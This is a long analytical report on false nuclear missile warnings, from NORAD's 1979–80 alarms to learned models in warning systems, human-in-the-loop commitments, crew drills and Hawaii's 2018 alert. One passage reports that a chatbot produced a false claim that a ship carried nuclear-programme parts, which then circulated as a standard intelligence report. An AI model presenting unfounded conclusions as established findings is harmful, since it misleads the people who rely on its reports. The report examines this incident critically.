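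The stronger solution was a cyclic redundancy code. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the two remainders. Real codes use a special binary arithmetic, but ordinary division by 97 shows the idea. A count of 0000 leaves a remainder of 0. If a fault changes the count to 0200, the remainder is 6, and if it changes it to 2020, the remainder is 80. Neither matches the attached 0, so the receiver discards the message. A typical code with a 16-bit remainder detects every burst of errors up to 16 bits long and misses only about one in 65,000 longer bursts. The code works only if the sender calculates the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part.

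The third cause was that NORAD's own screens received their information by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so they never showed the false missiles. The people best qualified to spot the error assumed that the other centres were seeing the same screen.

As in November, the physical cause remained uncertain. Engineers concluded that a 46-cent chip was responsible, and laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again, and in August that nobody knew why it had failed. Random 2s also do not account for the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the display of six on 6 June. The system contained 552 broadly similar circuit boards, all of commercial rather than military quality. It was therefore more important to prevent any faulty chip from producing a believable warning than to identify the one that had failed.

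### The repetition on 6 June

After the alarm of 3 June, programmers added what NORAD called a "software trap" to catch the error if it recurred. Staff also restored the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce and trace the fault.

On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon's conference ended within about four minutes, but false numbers kept appearing for another ten, and SAC ended its alert only after they stopped. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that officers did not call a threat assessment conference this time. GAO later listed one by mistake.

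Reproducing a fault is a sensible way to find it, but NORAD had to do so on computers that were still sending warnings to the bomber force. Programmers also had no copy of the system on which to test the trap, so it went untested until the second alarm.

### Eight contractors and the wrong computers

The GAO had been criticising the 427M programme since 1978. Eight contractors worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The programme office was in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for it to move to Colorado. When managers did move there in 1975, control of the contracts stayed in Massachusetts. A 1977 Air Force review found that efforts to integrate the separately developed parts were inadequate, and recommended a single contracting manager. The Massachusetts office rejected the idea. NORAD then signed a contract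 with one company that in effect duplicated a contract the company already had with the Massachusetts office.

The computers were the second problem. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered NORAD to use the standard machines chosen for military command centres worldwide. Those machines were not designed to process a continuous stream of data as it arrived. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software effort, on making the standard software do so. It postponed 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked the capacity, and tracked most objects in space with less accurate methods than planned. The programme ran $80 million to $100 million over budget and five years late.

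The role of these failures in causing the false alarms is less clear. GAO attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks. Hart and Goldwater were disturbed that several Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, but found no evidence that this had contributed to the June events. They blamed slow purchasing rules for the obsolete equipment, complaining that the military bought warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. GAO disagreed, pointing out that the purchasing phase had taken the normal 34 months and that the delays came afterwards.

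The programme's management problems probably contributed indirectly to the false alarms. The system was years late and still under development when officers began to rely on it, so tests and live warnings shared the same machines. Nobody was in charge of the whole programme, so nobody was clearly responsible for checking what would happen to messages passing between parts built by different companies. The most direct link is the refusal to pay for a separate test computer. NORAD got one after the alarms for $16 million, a fraction of what the programme had overspent.

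### The repairs

The new test centre opened in Colorado Springs in September 1980. It had no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, so engineers could write programs and test them until they failed without causing a false alarm. Its equipment worked like the live system.

NORAD also replaced the line-check messages with ones that had no field for the number of missiles. This may have been the best repair, because it does not depend on detecting an error. A fault would now have to produce an entire message of another type to show a false attack. Engineers added the cyclic redundancy code, a display of what NORAD was sending, and alarms that sounded there whenever a real warning went out. Until this work was finished, NORAD used a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and gave up some of the displays that helped officers analyse an attack in detail.

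The instructions to SAC's duty officer also changed. The officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. That June, the Joint Chiefs gave orders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

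Waiting for confirmation is risky because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's alert on 3 June prudent, and Brown (1980) stressed in *False Missile Alerts* that starting engines was routine and reversible. But an alert can also alarm the other side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing might respond in kind and start a chain reaction, and one official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Comparing two displays takes very little time, so the new rule seems worth the delay.

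In 1985, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had dealt with the specific faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Backup equipment could take over if the central communications computers failed. A continuous power supply was almost ready and would end the five or six minutes without power that had followed any failure of the commercial supply. In 1981, the Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from the order to use standard computers.

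But the standard computers were still in use. The Pentagon had promised to replace them by 1987 and now expected to do so in 1992 at the earliest. False events were still occurring. Bowsher reported that the 427M system did not keep its functions separate, which made its software very difficult to change. NORAD and the other three command centres also processed data differently, so they could reach different conclusions from the same information. The Air Force had known of this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences. The centres were supposed to check one another, and an officer who saw two displays disagree in a real attack might have wasted time looking for a fault.

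### What it takes to change a warning program safely

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest what should happen before a rewrite of the code that prepares NORAD's outgoing messages reaches a live screen.

Controlling changes to warning software requires an accurate record of what is already running. After the June alarms, the Air Force checked more than 400 circuits in the 427M system and found mistakes in the wiring and in the documents describing it. An engineer who relied on those documents would have planned changes from an incorrect description of the system. The record also has to include small emergency corrections to the code, which are easy to forget. Auditors found that NORAD kept these corrections to a minimum and controlled them tightly.

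The programmers should then work on a separate copy of the system, where they can run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after every change to check that it hasn't broken anything. NORAD's tests could use recordings of real launches, the falling rocket body of October 1979 and the Soviet exercise of March 1980, as well as messages deliberately filled with 2s. A trap that had passed a test with those messages would have been much more likely to work on 6 June.

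People who did not write the code should review it. NORAD's staff had long assumed that their own screens showed what they were sending, and an outsider might have questioned that assumption. The Pentagon brought in experts from industry and universities only after the alarms.

Someone must also have the authority to approve or refuse the change, and in the 1970s nobody had that authority over the whole 427M system. That person has to know that the new version will work with the software at every command centre, because the centres depend on one another's messages. Otherwise, even if each centre manages its own changes carefully, they can still end up with the mismatches that Bowsher found.

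If the new version fails in use, operators need to be able to restore the previous software quickly, which engineers call rollback. Rollback is normally enough, but it would not have helped in June 1980, when the fault was in a circuit that old and new versions shared. NORAD's backup computer was a better safeguard because it shared neither the circuit nor the code. It also showed officers less information, so someone had to decide how much they could do without.

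Strict configuration control would probably have prevented the alarm of November 1979 and the repeat alarm of 6 June. It would not have prevented the alarm of 3 June, when a part failed without anyone having changed anything. It also slows down urgent corrections. Any approval system needs a fast route for emergencies, as shown by the correction that reached the Patriot battery at Dhahran a day too late. Changes made by that route still need to be tested, as NORAD's trap shows.

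### Nuclear surety rules

The United States applies similar discipline to the software in its nuclear weapon systems. The Pentagon calls the aim "surety", meaning that the weapons are safe, secure and under control. Its published standards require positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to prevent arming or launch by mistake or deliberately without authority, and to keep the weapons secure. The Air Force bases its published safety criteria for nuclear weapon software on these standards. For the most critical programs, it has long used a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which a team independent of the developer searches the code for anything that could contribute to any of the events the standards are meant to prevent.

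The standards mainly cover software that could help to arm, launch or release a weapon. Much warning software may fall outside the strictest rules because it only reports how many missiles are coming. NORAD's multiplexer could not have launched a weapon, but its false warnings sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice in four days.

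## Learned models in warning systems: testing, retraining and the human-in-the-loop commitment

The NORAD warning programs that went wrong in 1979 and 1980 followed rules that people had written. A learned model instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers collect recordings of rocket launches, satellites, aircraft and glare, and label each one, for example as "missile" or "not a missile". A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model may tell a rocket from a sunlit cloud better than handwritten rules could, but nobody wrote the rule it applies, and that rule is hard to read. People still control such a system in advance, mainly by choosing the data, the tests and the alarm threshold.

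### What is in use and what is planned

Governments publish little about machine learning in NC3, and the available accounts use "AI" loosely. Sylvia Mishra of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, says in IST's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that sensors and early-warning components already use AI to identify and track possible threats, but she names no particular system. Automatic tracking is much older than modern machine learning, so her statement doesn't show how many learned models are in service. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the equipment detects.

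In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Their only example of continuing progress in nuclear operations is AI that helps protect NC3 against cyberattack.

Other uses were still in development when officials or companies described them. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing learned software for the Space Force in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the military was developing AI tools to support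 leaders' decisions. He wanted to bring a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports proposals made at a conference. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI could find the fastest and safest route for an order to reach the forces, and a Space Force colonel suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. All the officers on the panel wanted people to stay involved, and none proposed that software should decide on a launch.

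### Choices hidden in the data

Labelling training data for a warning system can involve a policy decision, and the person making it may be a contractor with thousands of recordings to get through. In March 1980, for example, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in an exercise. Someone preparing training data could label them "missile", which is accurate, or "no threat", which is what officers needed to know. A model trained on the first label would report the next such exercise, while one trained on the second might not. The same problem arises with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995.

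Engineers also decide which recordings to include, but they have no recordings of attacks, so every attack in the training data has to be either simulated or represented by a test launch. For a simulation, they choose how many missiles are launched, from where, with what decoys and in what sky conditions. If they mostly simulate hundreds of missiles at once, the model may learn to treat a large number as part of what makes an attack, and might then give a low score to a real attack with five missiles. Chambers and colleagues criticised the builders of the existing American system for assuming a massive attack. A reviewer can find that assumption in a design document, but it would be harder to find if it were spread across a million simulated images used to train a model.

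After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, British investigators could point to the criteria that were too broad. With a learned model, investigators would have no such criteria to look up. They could test it on thousands of slightly different aircraft and see which ones it classified as missiles. This would tell them a good deal about its behaviour but would not guarantee what it would do with the next aircraft. Handwritten software can also be hard to diagnose. NORAD's was readable in principle, but a review board still failed to discover how test data had reached the live screens in 1979.

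### What a confidence score means

A learned model usually gives each event a score between 0 and 1, and the system reports an attack when the score passes the alarm threshold. The score partly depends on how common attacks were in the training data, so a score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean a 99 percent chance of attack.

Suppose a set of sensor readings is 1,000 times more likely in an attack than in a harmless event. An ideal model multiplies 1,000 by the ratio of attacks to harmless events in its training data to get the odds of an attack, then converts those odds into a score. The last row of this invented example uses the real-world ratio, assuming 1,000 harmless events a year and one attack every 1,000 years.

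| Where the ratio comes from | Attacks to harmless events | Odds of attack | Score | Above a threshold of 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with few attacks | 1 to 99 | About 10 to 1 | 0.91 | No |
| Training data with many attacks | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | Yes |
| The real world | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | No |

If engineers retrain the model with many more simulated attacks to help it recognise attacks better, they move from the first row to the second. To trigger an alarm, the readings then need to be only 99 times more likely when there is an attack than when there is none, down from about 9,800 times. The system will raise more false alarms, even though nobody has decided to make it more sensitive and the threshold in the official documents is still 0.99.

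A competent engineering team would correct the scores for this effect. Real models also have flaws that are harder to correct, such as assigning very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. An official who approves a threshold should therefore ask how many false alarms and missed attacks that threshold will produce with this particular version of the model.

### Distribution shift

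Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can come from the equipment, as when a replacement satellite has a sharper sensor, or from the world, as when commercial space launches become more frequent.

War would bring a much larger shift in the sensor data. Most long-range missiles detected in peacetime are tests, usually launched one or a few at a time from familiar sites. A nuclear attack might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming, perhaps after weeks of conventional fighting had filled the infrared picture with fires and explosions. Recent wars have provided recordings of many real launches of shorter-range missiles. These should help a model recognise a hot exhaust, but they offer little evidence of how an intercontinental attack would unfold.

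An enemy can also cause a shift deliberately. Agahi suggests a model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. That seems a sensible way to rule out glare and forest fires. It would be less reliable against a new engine, or against an enemy who had learned how the model identifies missiles and built a rocket with a different signature.

Neuman, the Air Force general, argued that a human must stay in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the model's output was right. The conclusion holds only if that person has another source of information, because an officer who sees only the model's output is no better able than the model to detect bad data. In 1979, officers outside NORAD could reject its false warning of an attack because they also received data directly from some of the sensors.

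### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose officials will accept a learned model only if they are 95 percent confident that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack. The simplest test is to run the model on many harmless events and see whether it raises any false alarms.

If a model's true false-alarm rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, its chance of getting through *n* events without a false alarm would be 0.9999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 events, so a model that gets through 30,000 without a false alarm passes the test at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 real events a year, the test would take 30 years. If the model raised one false alarm along the way, officials would need about 47,000 events, or 47 years, to reach the same confidence.

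A shorter trial proves very little. A model that mistakes 1 event in 1,000, ten times the rate the standard allows, would still have a 37 percent chance of going a year without a false alarm.

Testing for missed attacks is even harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model detects at least 99 percent of attacks, it would have to be tested on 299 attacks and detect every one, but there have been no attacks to test it on.

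A computer can generate 30,000 simulated events quickly, but the calculation is valid only if they resemble the events to come. If the simulation's designers did not think of sunlight reflecting off high clouds into a satellite's sensor, as probably happened to the Soviet satellites in 1983, none of the 30,000 events will include it. Thirty thousand small variations on a hundred scenes also provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials.

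Engineers can reduce the problem by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings, so that the clouds, aircraft and sensor noise are genuine. A second team that has not seen the training simulations could simulate the test missiles, though both teams might rely on the same intelligence about the enemy. A claim that a model is "99.99 percent reliable" in simulation therefore covers only the attacks and accidents its testers imagined.

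### Changing a model that is in service

Warning organisations will want to retrain models when sensors change or an enemy tests a new missile. The controls that NORAD needed in 1980 still apply, including a separate copy of the system for testing and someone with authority to refuse a change, but learned models need several more.

The model should not keep learning in service, since every adjustment would make the earlier tests less relevant. The record of each version must include the training data, the labels, the trained weights, the software that prepares the sensor data and the threshold, because nobody could reproduce the model from the code alone.

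Engineers should test the model on held-out examples, which it never saw in training. If they keep adjusting the model after seeing the results, they gradually fit it to the test as well. A separate team should therefore keep some examples back and use them sparingly.

In parallel running, the new version of a model can process live data for months beside the old one, without being connected to any alarm. False alarms are too rare to compare in that time, but engineers can compare the scores that the two versions give to ordinary events. If the old version scores 20 harmless events above 0.5 and the new version, given the same data, scores 60 above 0.5, the engineers know that something has changed.

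**Drift monitoring.** After the switch, staff should keep comparing incoming data and scores with those recorded at approval. A rising average score may mean that a sensor is ageing, that the world has changed or that an attack is more likely. Monitoring can show that the scores are changing, but people have to find out why.

Rolling back to the previous version works if retraining caused the problem. It may fail if the data have changed, because the previous version was trained on readings from a satellite no longer in use. A simpler backup with handwritten rules would be safer, much as NORAD's backup computer was in 1980.

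Whoever approved the original threshold should also approve the retrained model, after seeing its expected rates of false alarms and missed attacks. Otherwise, the engineers will have changed an official's decision without that official's approval.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to retest an autonomous weapon when they change it after operational testing, and to check that its safety features still work. A change in the weapon's behaviour caused by machine learning is also a reason to retest it. But the directive covers only weapons, so these rules probably don't apply to warning models.

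American rules for medical software cover planned changes more fully. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and how each change could affect patients. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but generally needs one for any other change.

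A similar plan for missile warning might let engineers retrain a model on data from a replacement satellite, provided that the new version raised no more false alarms than the old one on a fixed set of recordings and missed none of the simulated attacks. Teaching the model to report a new class of weapon would require fresh approval. Its error rate in use would be harder to measure than that of medical software. A hospital can eventually learn whether most patients had the disease, so the manufacturer can find out how often its software was wrong. A warning centre can count false alarms, but it has no real attacks to use in checking for misses.

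Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing all kinds of AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note that a system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, and they worry that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few. A model that served a single warning centre could easily fall below this threshold, although an error in it would matter more than an error in a tool used by thousands of clerks.

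### "Critical to informing and executing"

The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a nearly identical promise two months earlier. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but not over the actions that inform it.

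The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares these statements. In July 2026 it found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but opposes including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them.

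American law is also narrower than the 2022 promise. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. It also protects the checks on whether an order is genuine. It does not mention informing the president's decisions, and another paragraph describes AI as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure. The section sets no test, deadline or penalty.

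In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, omitting the words "all actions critical to" from the earlier commitment. The new wording could be stricter, since it has no exception for steps that aren't critical, or looser, since one officer who passes on a computer's assessment might satisfy it.

In ordinary English, "informing" should include setting a threshold or choosing training data. If the threshold is too high, the system may never alert anyone to an attack, so few actions could be more critical to informing a president. But the phrase "in the loop" suggests a narrower meaning. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. That describes a person acting during an engagement, not an engineer labelling images years earlier.

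A very broad reading would also be impractical. Programs already delete duplicate missile reports automatically, and the warning network could not work if a person had to approve every such step. The commitment's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "critical", which no public document defines. Under a very weak reading, a government could say that humans are involved in informing the president whatever its software does, because people choose every threshold and collect every set of training data. In the retraining example above, people chose the data and the threshold, but nobody chose the new alarm rate.

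A workable reading of the human-in-the-loop commitment would be that a named official must approve the error rates of any model whose output can start or stop a warning conference, and approve them again after each retraining. Nothing in the published commitments requires this. The Senate committee's draft for the 2027 defence act would forbid using AI for any decision to launch, but it doesn't address the use of AI in warning either. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

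### A false report in a familiar format

American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after an AI error, which shows how little a human in the loop may know. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

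People were involved at every stage. One asked the question, others read the report, and others ordered the operation. The standard format seems to have made the claim look as if it had passed the usual checks. CNN also reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

A false report written by a chatbot could also affect nuclear warning, although the ship incident was not a nuclear warning and such a chatbot is a different kind of model from one that classifies infrared signals. NORAD's staff add intelligence to sensor data when they judge whether a warning is valid. A false report that an enemy was preparing to attack could therefore make a false alarm from the sensors much more convincing to the people who are supposed to catch the error.

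Human control worked in the end because officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. They had time to do so even after aircraft had taken off. Officers assessing a missile warning have a few minutes, so engineers have to design the system in advance to show them the original evidence quickly.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Arms Control Association's feature article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams of the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes a way to identify missing safeguards. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems are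 protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

Williams argues that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer be true, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. She also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. Few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, so a review team would need specialists in each.

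Such a team could begin by listing every learned model whose output might reach a warning conference, including models in intelligence agencies that are not usually considered part of NC3. For each model, the team could ask who labelled the data, who wrote the simulated attacks and who approved the last retraining. It could also write its own simulated attacks and run them through a copy of the system.

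The reviews would be hard to keep independent, because only people with high security clearances could see the details, and many of them would have worked on the systems or for their suppliers. Countries would presumably keep their findings secret from one another. Mishra notes that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed how to test the robustness of algorithms in sensitive systems, so a country could not easily judge whether another's review had been thorough. Engineers could also retrain a model several times between reviews, which take place every few years, so reviewers would have to judge the procedure for changing models as well as the version in use at the time.

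## Drills and training: shaping what crews will do

Training is a way to control in advance what people will do. An instructor who drills a crew every month largely decides how that crew will respond to an alarm years later, much as a programmer decides how a machine will respond by writing a rule. But crews also learn things from drills that nobody meant to teach them, such as how seldom an alarm is real.

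### What a launch crew practises

Two officers at a time run the underground control centre for a group of American land-based missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) uses a 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapons to list the steps between an order and a launch. The crew receives and decodes the message. They check that it is valid and authentic, which means confirming with secret codes that it came from someone entitled to send it. If the weapon has an electronic lock, they unlock it. They must finish within a time limit that depends on the weapon. To launch, both officers must turn their switches together, and normally a crew in a second control centre must do the same.

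The need for agreement stops one officer from launching alone. This safeguard lapsed for a time in October 1962, when the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis. Launch equipment and codes were usually stored separately, but no guards were free to escort them, so the Air Force kept everything in the silo, where a single operator could have fired an armed missile. This account comes from a Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list of mishaps that relies largely on Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*.

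Authentication protects against a false order. The same list includes a practical joke, reported in 1971, in which a crew recorded a launch message and played it when their replacements came on duty. The new crew were horrified, but under normal conditions they could not have launched anything without confirmation from outside.

Crews judge whether a message is genuine and decide what to do about a broken component or an intruder. Training aims to take away the larger decisions, such as whether an attack is really under way or whether the president's response is wise. This makes sense because officers underground have no radar screen or intelligence reports and would be guessing. But the training also means that a mistaken order with the right codes would meet little resistance at the last step.

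STRATCOM's measure of crews reflects the same priority. The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step in time. A crew that would act just as readily on a forged message could still score perfectly on that measure, although other inspections may test for this.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly tests. Investigators had found the answers by accident on the phones of officers they suspected of using illegal drugs. Four officers had sent answers to others by text message and photograph, and the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013.

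Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, gave the results that March at a briefing published by the Defense Department (2014). Investigators had reviewed 88 cases and found evidence of misconduct in 79. The wing had roughly 200 missile officers, so about two in five were involved. Some had cheated once and others many times. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that five had not cheated but had known about it and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine leaders for failing to supervise their crews, and the wing commander resigned.

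Each officer took three written tests of about thirty questions each month. Some covered what the Air Force calls emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles, according to the Flathead Beacon. The officers also had a monthly session in a launch simulator, which was meant for practice but had become another graded test. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders wanted 100, and in some cases they based promotions on the scores alone. Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass and that they cheated to get perfect scores. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigators also blamed commanders for sending mixed signals by pressing for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-breaking.

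Wilson's assurance that the officers were competent is plausible but hard to check, because the cheating had made their test scores unreliable. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating* reports that scores were among the lowest of the year in the summer of 2013, even though dozens of officers were allegedly cheating at the time. The Air Force replied that the tests varied from month to month, which is a reason not to read much into any of the scores.

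Other checks gave conflicting results. That August the wing failed an inspection because of errors in an exercise, though Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection* says the errors did not involve command and control of nuclear weapons. PBS reports that reviewers had called the missile force "thoroughly professional" the same year.

The most worrying finding is that lieutenants and captains who were unsure were phoning their squadron commanders for permission to make decisions that were properly theirs. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. People who learn that any visible mistake may end their careers are unlikely to speak up when something looks wrong.

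The Air Force stopped recording scores beyond pass or fail. It also planned to copy its aircrew system, in which evaluators watch people at work and give them simulated emergencies over a seventeen-month cycle. A reporter asked how anyone could evaluate a launch crew in the field when the crew could not launch a missile. Wilson answered that evaluators could watch the daily judgments crews make in looking after the missiles, and use the simulator for the rest. This is sensible, but crews would still perform the launch itself only in a simulator.

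### Two alarms in October 1962

Crews also draw conclusions from how often drills happen. In the late 1950s, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, American bomber crews took off on alerts without knowing whether they were on a test or going to war. According to a veteran's recollections in Aero-Web's *A Terrible Wednesday*, the alarm horn often sounded more than once during a week on alert, but commanders cut back practice alarms when international tension was high. Crews running to their aircraft in an ordinary week could therefore assume it was a drill, but they had less reason to assume so in a tense week.

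The Cuban missile crisis was such a period. On 22 October 1962 NORAD scattered 155 interceptors among 20 bases, according to an article by its historian (American Historical Association, 2014). Many of the bases were poorly equipped, and crews had to be ready to take off in five minutes. The interceptors at Volk Field in Wisconsin carried nuclear weapons for destroying Soviet bombers in the air. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts while the forces were at DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* (McMullen, Volan and colleagues) also records that an air division on the Pacific coast cancelled its exercises.

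Around midnight on 25 October a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, later found to be a bear, climbing the security fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the horn ordering the interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that a world war had begun. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) quotes one of them, Dan Barry, as remembering "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles". A commander telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft, which had begun to move.

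Sagan told Racket that these were single-seat aircraft, so once they were airborne, the only safeguards against using the weapon would have been each pilot's determination and training. He also thought there were many steps between this and an all-out nuclear war.

Cancelling drills makes an alarm more likely to be real, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a fault sets off the alarm is 1 in 100. If commanders also hold one drill a week, about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If they cancel the drills, about one in eleven will be. Because drills had been cancelled, the Volk Field pilots were right to take the alarm more seriously than usual, but on these figures a fault would still be ten times likelier than an attack. The pilots seem to have behaved as if an attack were the only remaining explanation.

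The alarm at Moorestown, New Jersey, three days later, happened during a test. Shortly before nine in the morning, radar operators there were running a tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. Nothing exploded at the predicted time, and the operators then reported what had gone wrong. (In 1979 test data reached NORAD's screens through its computers, whereas at Moorestown people passed it on themselves.)

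The Moorestown operators had every reason to know that a test was in progress. That should have protected them, but the satellite gave them a real radar track alongside the simulated one. The crisis had also removed two ordinary checks. Radars with overlapping coverage were not operating, and the centre that normally told Moorestown when to expect satellites had been busy with other work. It is unclear whether anyone at NORAD headquarters knew about the tape. If nobody did, headquarters staff, much like the Volk Field pilots, had an alarm and knew of no drill that could explain it.

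### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at Hawaii's state emergency agency sent a false missile warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The warning system was civil, the agency controlled no weapons, and US Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for warning the state, knew throughout that there was no missile. The case is still useful because investigators described the drill in unusual detail. Most of the account below comes from *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation by an investigator at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks.

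The agency often ran its missile drill without notice to make it more like a real emergency. The supervisor of the midnight shift decided to run one during the change of shift at eight in the morning because responding would be difficult then. He told the incoming supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing officers and so was not in the room to supervise those arriving.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the watch centre, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included "this is not a drill". Wiley says the recording departed from the agency's drill script. In the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018) suggests that the supervisor had recorded the text of a real notification from the agency's manual.

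Everyone else in the room understood it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. He refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not judge whether this was true or whether he had chosen the wrong option. The FCC's final report accepted his account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Oliveira found that colleagues had worried about his performance for more than ten years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

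If the officer did believe it, he did what the agency had trained him to do. The checklist went straight from receiving the call to sounding the sirens and sending the alert, with no step for confirming that the caller was Pacific Command. A missile crew, by contrast, has to authenticate an order before acting on it.

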